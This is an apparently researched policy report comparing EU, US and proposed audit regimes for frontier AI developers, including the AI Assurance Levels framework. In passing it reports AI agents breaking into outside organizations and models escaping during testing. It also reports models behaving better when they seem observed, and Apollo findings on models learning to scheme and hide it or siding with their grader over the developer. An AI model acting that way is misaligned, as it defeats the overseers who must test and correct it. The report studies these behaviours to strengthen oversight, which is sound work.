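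This support doesn't guarantee that the evaluator provision will stay in the bill. California legislators have removed audit requirements from several earlier bills, and even Mowshowitz, who endorses this one, assumes that they will fix its technical problems. Newsom, whose administration recommended continuous outside oversight, leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will decide whether to sign the bill.

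Congress could also block AB 1. The FRONTIER Act is a greater threat to it than the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which Newsweek points to, because the FRONTIER Act's limits on state law have no end date. Those limits would probably cover California's evaluators if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written. Only the very largest developers would then have a continuing outside assessor, which they would choose themselves.

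## The European Union's Code of Practice: outside evaluation and internal assurance

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding safety duties for companies that build the most capable models, and since August 2, 2026 the EU can fine companies that break them. But the Act doesn't require an outside audit of these companies. The detailed commitments on outside evaluators and internal assurance are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the large developers have signed.

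Under the Code, outsiders test models, and people inside the company assess whether its safety processes are good enough. Unlike the US texts, the Code names an internal audit function as one way to do that assessment.

### What is law and what is a promise

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", meaning models at the frontier of capability that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold that California's AB 1 would adopt. Article 55(1) requires the developer to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack.

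Article 55 doesn't specify who must run the evaluations. A recital, which helps interpret the Act but isn't binding, mentions both internal and independent external testing. *AI Audits*, a 2025 legal memo, concludes that the Act's compulsory third-party audits apply to high-risk AI systems and that Article 55 imposes no general audit requirement.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns these broad duties into ten commitments. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted it, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters call the Code voluntary and describe the chapter as one way of complying. A developer that doesn't sign must still satisfy Article 55 by other means.

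Signing the code and keeping every promise in it doesn't guarantee that a company is complying with the Act. The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* acknowledges that adherence isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that developers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but only formal European standards create a legal presumption of it. The study adds, citing the Commission's proposal, that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, removed the Commission's power to declare a code generally valid across the EU.

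The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so the number of signatories overstates its reach.

### When an outsider must test a model

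Signatories promise in Appendix 3.5 to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in addition to their own. The promise applies separately to each systemic risk. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that hires a biology laboratory to test its model still needs an external evaluator to test it for cyberattack risk.

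The evaluations are part of a full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must generally do so every six months, although it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

Signatories also promise to keep checking a model at chosen points in development before its release, but these checks can be "lighter-touch" tests without outsiders. A developer could therefore use a new model internally for months before any outside evaluator saw it. The Code forbids a company to continue using a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable, but the company would make that judgment alone during those months.

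The signatory chooses the evaluator, which must have expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and suitable security procedures. The evaluator must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory and be free of its control when reaching conclusions. California's criteria for independent verification organizations use similar language.

As in California, it's unclear what share of its income an evaluator can earn from one developer and still be independent. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organizations discussed the proposed system in July 2026, and some suggested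 ways to score financial and management independence. The Office's report of October 21 gives its current views, which may change.

Companies must give evaluators much better access than outside testers have usually had. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal computations, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must also provide relevant information, such as earlier test results, and enough computing power and engineering help. They may not store or analyze the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, so they can't quietly train a model to pass the tests.

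The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks. This is not a fixed minimum, but a company that allowed three days would have trouble justifying such a short period.

By the time of release, the company normally sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains the choice of evaluators, the access they had, and whether their findings influenced the decision to release. It includes any outside reports that confidentiality agreements allow. The company can redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

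The Code calls for outside scrutiny to continue after a model's release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators, chosen under published criteria, free access to the model. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the company can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

### How wide the exceptions are

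A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. Suppose a developer released Model A in January after a full assessment with outside tests. It plans to release Model B in September, and its own quick benchmarks give these scores:

| Systemic risk | Model A | Model B | Does B need an outside evaluation? |
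|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 54% | 53% | Probably not |
| Harmful manipulation | 61% | 61% | Probably not |
| Cyberattacks | 48% | 67% | Yes |
| Loss of control | 40% | 41% | Depends on what else has changed |

Model B counts as similarly safe for a given risk only if it scores no more than negligibly higher than Model A, although the developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Model B clearly fails this test for cyberattacks. For loss of control, a difference of one percentage point could be measurement error. But if Model B can work unattended for two days and Model A for only two hours, the developer could hardly call them similarly safe.

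The exception therefore applies to relatively few models that are much more capable than their predecessors, but to many that are smaller, cheaper or slightly revised. This is sensible in principle, since evaluators are scarce and testing a weaker model again may reveal little.

The exception has two weaknesses besides leaving the comparison to the developer. First, the earlier model may never have had an outside evaluation, because any model released before the Code's publication can serve as the reference if the developer has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Second, small increases could accumulate, because the Code doesn't expressly stop a developer from comparing Model C with Model B, and then Model D with Model C. If the developer disregarded a two-point gain each time, Model E would score eight points higher than Model A, the only one outsiders had tested. However,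 the developer has to allow for uncertainty in each comparison and justify the comparison to the AI Office, which could object to a chain like this.

For the cyberattack test, the developer could still use the other exception. It must show "early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. A call of that length followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, even if the two sides agree on a contract immediately. A developer that opened its call six weeks before launch could find a good evaluator but have too little time left to complete the test.

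The Code doesn't define "early", set a reasonable fee, or expressly require the developer to postpone the launch. A developer could offer a fee that no serious evaluator would accept and then report that its search had failed. But it would have to justify the missing evaluation in its Model Report, and the AI Office could reject a search designed to fail, because the Code requires signatories to interpret their commitments in light of its purpose.

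A developer that can't find an evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose its framework rules out releasing a model that can complete more than 30 percent of a set of realistic cyberattacks. The model completes 24 percent in the developer's own tests, and the developer adds a safety margin of 5 points, so the model passes at 29 percent. If the developer added 3 more points because no outsider had checked the result, the model would fail at 32 percent. But the developer chooses how many points to add, and if it added only 1, the model would pass at 30 percent.

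The AI Office's scoring system could widen or narrow this exception. Strict standards would keep out weak evaluators but also make it easier for developers to claim that no qualified evaluator was available.

### Assurance to the board

In Measure 8.1, signatories promise to define who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance about it. The last three roles closely match the three lines model. Assurance here means telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk are adequate.

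The Code refers to internal audit several times, with different force:

| Words in Measure 8.1 | Effect on a signatory |
|---|---|
| "Providing internal and, as appropriate, external assurance about the adequacy" of its processes | Binding as a promise: someone must have this responsibility. Internal assurance is always part of it, and external assurance only where appropriate |
| "if available, internal assurance providers (e.g. an internal audit function)" | Illustrates who could share the responsibility |
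| "a Chief Audit Executive, a Head of Internal Audit" | Examples of who could lead the work under an optional model arrangement |
| "supported by an internal audit function, or equivalent" | A condition of the optional arrangement |

A company that adopts the optional arrangement in full, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. The arrangement requires a board committee or independent body to oversee systemic risk, executives to manage it, and a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, who monitors it and doesn't run research or product development. It also requires someone in charge of assurance, supported by an internal audit function or an equivalent.

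A signatory therefore doesn't need a chief audit executive or an internal audit function. But if it has neither, it may have to persuade the AI Office that its board gets reliable assurance in some other way. The US texts require less, since they leave internal audit to the company's discretion.

The Code doesn't define "equivalent", and much depends on how the word is read. If the head of safety designs a company's biological tests and then assures the board that they are adequate, the company has assigned the responsibility, but to someone who is judging their own work. The Code expressly separates the monitoring executive from research and product development, but has no similar rule separating the assurance provider from the safety team. The purpose of assurance suggests that they should be separate, and a signatory that didn't separate them would have a weak case for claiming that it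 complied.

The European Commission's legal analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) finds that Measure 8.1 needs clarification more than the two accompanying measures, on resources and risk culture. It compares the provisions with best practice in other safety-critical industries and offers companies a detailed checklist. The analysis doesn't amend the Code.

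Internal auditors could also help review a signatory's framework. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, a signatory must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework. The FRONTIER Act would have outsiders answer both questions, but the Code doesn't require an outsider for either. It also doesn't expressly require the signatory to send this assessment to the AI Office. A signatory needs an independent review of its security only if its own expertise is inadequate.

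Small and medium-sized companies have a lighter option, which is for the board to assess the processes periodically. Under the EU's usual definition, an independent company with 200 employees and almost no revenue can qualify, even if it spends heavily on computing. Such a company could train a dangerous model and still meet the safe harbor's conditions without an internal audit function.

### What signatories have published

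Signatories have published more about outside testing than about internal assurance. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the following month. METR mainly studied the dangers of a model acting autonomously. That work is relevant to loss of control, but it couldn't satisfy the Code's commitment on harmful manipulation.

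The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight companies with the Code's rules on outside evaluators. The eight include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as four developers that haven't signed the Code. Such a comparison can show whether companies reported outside tests. The public has a harder time telling whether a company was entitled to skip one, because the company gives its justification to the AI Office.

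Microsoft's 2025 framework places its frontier models under the company's existing internal audit and board oversight. Anthropic promised in its 2025 safety policy that an outside reviewer would check about once a year whether it had followed its main procedures. This is closer to the Illinois audit than anything the Code requires. OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied on an internal group to review safeguards and advise the company's leaders. That group resembles the Code's support and monitoring role more than its assurance role, because it takes part in the decisions that an auditor would later check.

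Outside reviewers have begun to check whether these documents provide for internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a criterion on whether a framework provides for independent assurance, typically from an internal audit team. A framework could meet this criterion even if the audit team had never examined a model release. Signatories don't have to publish internal audit reports, so outsiders can't easily check whether the team has done so.

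The companies may have changed their arrangements since 2025. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code, two days before enforcement began.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply. The amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this delay doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

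The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, far above the Illinois limits.

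These fines are for breaking the Act, not the Code. To fine a signatory for skipping an outside evaluation without a valid exception, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed in its duties under Article 55. The omission would be useful evidence, and the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This would avoid the main weakness of the Code's system, because the developer wouldn't choose the evaluators. But the Commission can order such an evaluation only to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, so these evaluations aren't a regular check on every developer.

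So far the AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and says the formal powers are for cases where talks aren't enough. The Office also has a panel of 60 independent experts and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

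Access has been slow in at least one case. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month delay. The article appeared on September 10, so most of the delay probably came before the Commission could demand access.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organizations. It also reported that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in late November that the Commission was questioning both companies.

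The uncertainty exists because the Act mainly regulates models that a company has placed on the EU market, and a model under test may not be on any market. The Code more clearly covers risks during development, and its signatories promise an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. But if the Act doesn't cover these models, the Commission will have little power to enforce that promise.

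The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies submit. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged its projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that developers still partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. More staff alone wouldn't solve that problem. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices so that the Office and others can at least see them.

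European officials are considering stationing outside evaluators at developers more permanently, much like the evaluators that California's AB 1 would assign. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. The AI Office will hold a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks for proposals on how long evaluators should stay, whether they should rotate, and when a developer may redact or delay their findings.

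## AI Assurance Levels: a proposed standard for frontier audits

The laws, bills and codes described so far provide for outside checks that vary widely in depth. A favorable report might follow three weeks of tests on a single model or six months of interviews and record checks. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers could tell such reports apart. The levels range from AAL-1, where the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, to AAL-4, where the auditor allows for the possibility that the company is determined to cheat.

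Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AVERI the same month, as Fortune (2026) reported. AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that the nonprofit plans to run early pilots, not to become the industry's regular auditor. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that might take on that role, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical problems better than almost anyone, but they also stand to benefit from more auditing.

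### What counts as a frontier audit

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier audit as outsiders verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. A university team that finds a flaw in a public chatbot has done useful work, but not an audit in this sense.

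Unlike the US laws, the proposed standard defines "frontier" systems as general-purpose systems whose abilities are no more than a year behind the best, however much computing they took to train. A developer couldn't avoid an audit by finding a training method that uses less computing, as it could in Illinois. But someone would have to choose the benchmarks that measure the gap, and a company near the one-year limit would have a reason to dispute them.

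The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, theft or sabotage of the company's assets, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The frontier laws in California and New York don't address the last kind.

An auditor would examine the whole organization, including models that only employees use, which sometimes have wider permissions than any version customers use. The audit would also cover computing hardware, because its records can reveal models that nobody mentioned to the auditor.

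The paper's other requirements fill several gaps in the laws:

- **Access.** Auditors need decision logs, incident reports, staff interviews and versions of the model without safeguards. To protect secrets, they can work on company premises or divide the most sensitive material among themselves. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they should draw an adverse conclusion.
- **Independence.** Lead auditors should own no shares in the developer, and audit firms shouldn't depend heavily on one client. Other professions often set the warning line at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. That may be too strict here, since an evaluator with four equal clients would get 25 percent from each.
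- **Monitoring.** Auditors should review slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review, and automated checks should watch for daily changes. A conclusion should lapse when the facts behind it change.
- **Reporting.** The report should state its assurance level and anything it leaves out. The board should get the full text. The public should get at least a summary, which the auditor has confirmed is fair. In Illinois, the auditor has no such say over the developer's overview.

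An internal audit function couldn't do this work alone, in the authors' view, because it isn't independent enough to convince outsiders.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that any model able to help a novice make a biological weapon always runs with an effective filter, for both customers and employees.

An AAL-1 audit of this claim would focus on one system and usually take a few weeks. The auditor can question several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, and switch the filters on and off. The company supplies an organization chart, an overview of its safeguards, and written statements about training. The auditor also interviews a few key employees.

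In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might find that the unfiltered model gives useful help with a pathogen and that the filter blocks 97 of 100 harmful requests. But the auditor would have to assume that customers get the same model and filter, and that no riskier model is running elsewhere. The audit can expose an honest mistake, such as a filter that plainly doesn't work, but it can't rule out deliberate concealment.

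An AAL-2 audit takes months and covers company practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor gets partial access to the models' internal workings, samples of training and test logs, and records of how the company divides its computing power. The company also hands over its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests instead of accepting its results. Statistical fingerprints help confirm that the model being audited is the one customers use.

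This auditor might learn from an interview that researchers have been using an unfiltered copy since March, or find that the company reported only the best of five test runs. AAL-2 can catch carelessness and selective reporting in the areas the auditor samples. The auditor still assumes that those areas are typical and that the company isn't actively lying. Managers who kept a secret model out of the records and briefed staff on what to say would probably deceive the auditor.

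At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years and can examine any system or decision and interview anyone relevant. The auditor has full access to the models' internals, sees training data and internal messages about safety, and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the developer must pay for the audit.

The most distinctive tool at this level is compute accounting, which compares the computation a company's chips have performed with the computation the company has disclosed. Suppose the chips performed 10^27 operations in three months, and the disclosed projects account for 9.4 × 10^26. The missing 6 × 10^25 would be enough to train a model well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so the auditor would have to find out what the company used them for.

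AAL-3 should expose most concealment, including a large secret training run. This assumes the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. If insiders tamper with the monitoring, or a supplier alters the chips, the auditor could receive a complete and consistent set of false numbers.

AAL-4 is for readers who won't accept those assumptions. Several independently chosen teams verify the company continuously and inspect its data centers at short notice. Chips produce cryptographic evidence of what software they ran, and auditors take some chips apart to look for tampering. Whistleblowers earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. These measures are meant to detect even a fairly small secret run, or a copy of the model with its filter removed, at a company with the money and will to hide it. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed. The proposal borrows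 the standard from arms control and suggests that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
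| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

The authors call the cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

Higher levels mainly give readers more reason to believe that the auditor saw everything. They also bring more thorough tests, but they can't guarantee that a test measures the right thing. If no one has a biological test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones, an AAL-4 auditor could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the company tested every model, but the results wouldn't show which models are dangerous.

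### Why the authors start with the lower levels

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers because it matches the best current practice. Evaluators have already done audits at this level, and these audits give outsiders more to rely on than the company's own claims.

The proposal recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their newest systems are the least understood and potentially the most dangerous, so a mistaken audit would do more harm. The leading group could, for example, include any company that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best. When the proposal was written, AAL-3 looked very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 looked infeasible.

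Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A $1 million audit would be 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold. A bigger weakness is that both recommended levels largely rely on the company being honest, even though commercial pressure to play down risks is one of the main reasons for using outside auditors.

The lower levels are still worth having. Many failures come from haste or poor record-keeping, which an AAL-2 audit can detect. An audit also makes dishonesty harder, because an executive who could otherwise have published a vague reassurance must give specific answers to someone who may check them. But a clean AAL-1 or AAL-2 report is not evidence that a company has no secret models.

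### What outside reviewers have done so far

At the end of 2025, most outside assessments were one-time tests, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators test them again. Brundage and colleagues identified a few assessments that went further. Outsiders had reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its open model gpt-oss, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models.

The paper also describes an October 2025 review by METR (2025) as one of the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of this argument, along with other material from the company.

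METR repeated the exercise in March 2026 for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

METR's next review was much more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little danger of Opus 4.6 or the company's weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

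METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the changes Anthropic was expected to make to the report and still finds the support inadequate. This is good evidence that a voluntary reviewer can criticize a company in public. It also shows why an auditor should report on the reasoning as well as the conclusion, since a company that reaches the right answer from a weak survey could easily reach the wrong one next time.

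These reviews started from an argument that the company had written. A reviewer can find flaws in such an argument, but may never learn about a risk the company left out. In a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. This is closer to the organization-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues want, although the companies took part voluntarily.

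Companies can also limit what outside investigators examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' communications from about 1,300 transcripts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the agreed scope excluded how the behavior had arisen in training. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did, but not an important part of why they did it.

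The reviews also don't happen every time. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's managers, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but it hadn't done so when the newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discussed the report.

### Missing criteria and unreliable tests

Auditors need to know what counts as a good result, but Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier audits have no generally accepted criteria with enough detail and that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards. This is mainly a problem for adequacy assessments. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, assessors and their supervisor would largely set the standard for comparing benefits and risks.

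The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a poorly designed system could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A high assurance level wouldn't prevent this, because an auditor could have complete access and reach a well-supported answer to a question that hardly matters. The paper's rule that reports must disclose their scope would help readers notice omissions if they knew what the audit should have covered.

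Brundage and colleagues reply that standards should set lasting goals and let auditors change their methods. If a regulator required one particular virology test for five years, companies would learn to pass it, and it would become outdated as models improved. To keep developers from seeking out the most lenient auditor, Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit overseer modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The overseer would set standards under government supervision and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

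Nobody has created that body, but several groups have begun work on standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bans payment that depends on the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, has written guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI (2026) describes the guidance as the network's first best-practice document.

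In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft four-stage method for designing AI evaluations and took comments until October 6, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already drafted advice on automated benchmark tests, as NIST (2026) reported in February. Such guides should make tests more consistent, but someone will still have to decide what score indicates too much danger.

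Models can be harder to test because they may respond differently depending on who appears to be using them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an experiment that the research laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026. The researchers gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognized the person, while newer ones no longer visibly do so.

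An auditor could therefore see a better-behaved model than the public does. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random sampling of conversations doesn't help auditors anticipate new problems. Sampling can show whether a model behaves differently in tests, but it reveals little about a danger that hasn't yet appeared in ordinary use.

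Some warning signs may also disappear before an auditor arrives. In July 2026, Apollo Research argued that a model might begin to scheme, or pursue its own goals deceptively, partway through training and then learn to hide it. MINT Research reports a related experiment by Apollo on versions of an OpenAI model saved at different stages of training. In one scenario, a late version sided with the system that graded it over the developer's preferences 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier version.

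Apollo wants outsiders to examine these intermediate versions, the training data, and how the developer responded to warning signs. An AAL-1 auditor may see several versions of a model but has to rely on the company's account of its training. The training log samples available at AAL-2 would help if they came from the right part of the run.

### Too few auditors and too many releases

Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. He also considers access to staff more important than access to files, because a million documents are useless if nobody can explain which ones matter.

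Both points increase the demand for specialists, who are scarce. If an AAL-2 audit took ten specialists six months, yearly audits of six developers would occupy 30 specialists full time, and most people with the right skills could earn more at the developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) described the field of AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

Like Homewood and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues would pair specialist evaluators with larger firms, but they would add a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the result. They would also train academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills, and accredit auditors at several levels of expertise. These measures would probably produce enough auditors for AAL-1 much sooner than for AAL-3, where auditors stay at one company for years.

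The shortage makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, lists such conflicts among the problems California faces, along with the difficulty of auditing a technology with so many uses. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

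One remedy is to change how auditors are paid. The paper called for progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that don't make auditors depend on the companies they examine. Brundage has since suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that developers pay for audits but don't choose their auditors. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a body to accredit and fund evaluators. A central fund could also support training, which individual clients have little reason to pay for.

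Frequent releases would remain a problem even with enough auditors. If an audit took six months and the developer released a new model every two months, the final report would describe a model three versions old. The paper acknowledges that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and it describes findings at AAL-1 as especially short-lived.

The proposed schedule of yearly, event-based and automated checks answers part of this objection. A rule that requires two signatures before a release may stay the same through ten models, so an auditor doesn't have to start again with each one. But the auditor must know which changes invalidate an earlier finding, and the paper acknowledges that there is no consensus on this. Loosening a filter slightly might not matter for one model but could be a serious danger for a more capable one.

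### Pilots and gradual adoption

One pilot tested a way to give auditors access without exposing secrets. Outside evaluators usually send their questions to a developer's computers, where the developer could read them and train its next model to pass. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but developers almost never share the weights.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute had tested a small Gemini model, working with the software group OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the tests worked. The evaluators' unreleased questions and the model's weights entered a secure area of a computer in encrypted form, and both sides had to approve the code before it ran. Google couldn't read the questions, and the evaluators couldn't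 copy the weights.

According to MINT Research, the partners couldn't inspect all of Google's code, they relied partly on Google's own services to verify that the secure area was genuine, and the model fit on a single chip, unlike the largest models. Encryption added less than 5 percent to the computing cost, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. AVERI accepted no payment. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

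The pilot makes higher assurance levels somewhat more plausible, because it removes one reason for developers to refuse access. But it tested a model rather than the company, so the technique wouldn't reveal whether Google had other models or whether its managers acted on bad results.

Brundage and colleagues don't expect developers to adopt the whole system at once. Governments could begin by requiring an audit at a stated level before they buy AI for health care or defense. Insurers and business customers could ask for the same reports. Lawmakers could later require audits of every company above a threshold, with higher levels for the most advanced. Brundage and colleagues also want regular public estimates of how many audits the field can do competently, because demand beyond that number would encourage auditors to cut corners.

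This gradual approach is a reasonable answer to the shortage of auditors, but it leaves gaps in the meantime. A developer that doesn't sell to governments, or has no product at all, would feel little pressure to be audited. Careful companies would pay for audits while less careful ones avoided them, so the authors think voluntary adoption probably won't be enough.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the end of January, they are also to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring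 a firm for a three-week AAL-1 review of one product.

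## Proposals for an internal audit function at AI developers

An internal audit function works at a company all year, while outside auditors sometimes stay only three weeks. Brundage and colleagues doubt that such a team could convince outsiders on its own, but two papers examine what it could do for a frontier developer. Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued for one in an article first posted in 2023 and revised in 2024. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) then set out how a company might build one.

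### Why a developer would need one

Schuett starts with the board's dependence on executives for information. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives know more and may want something different. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the board as the principal and the executives as its agents. A head of safety who chose a weak test for biological risks has little reason to tell the board that it is weak. If the internal auditors reported to the head of safety, or to a chief executive eager to launch, that manager could tone down their findings before the board saw them.

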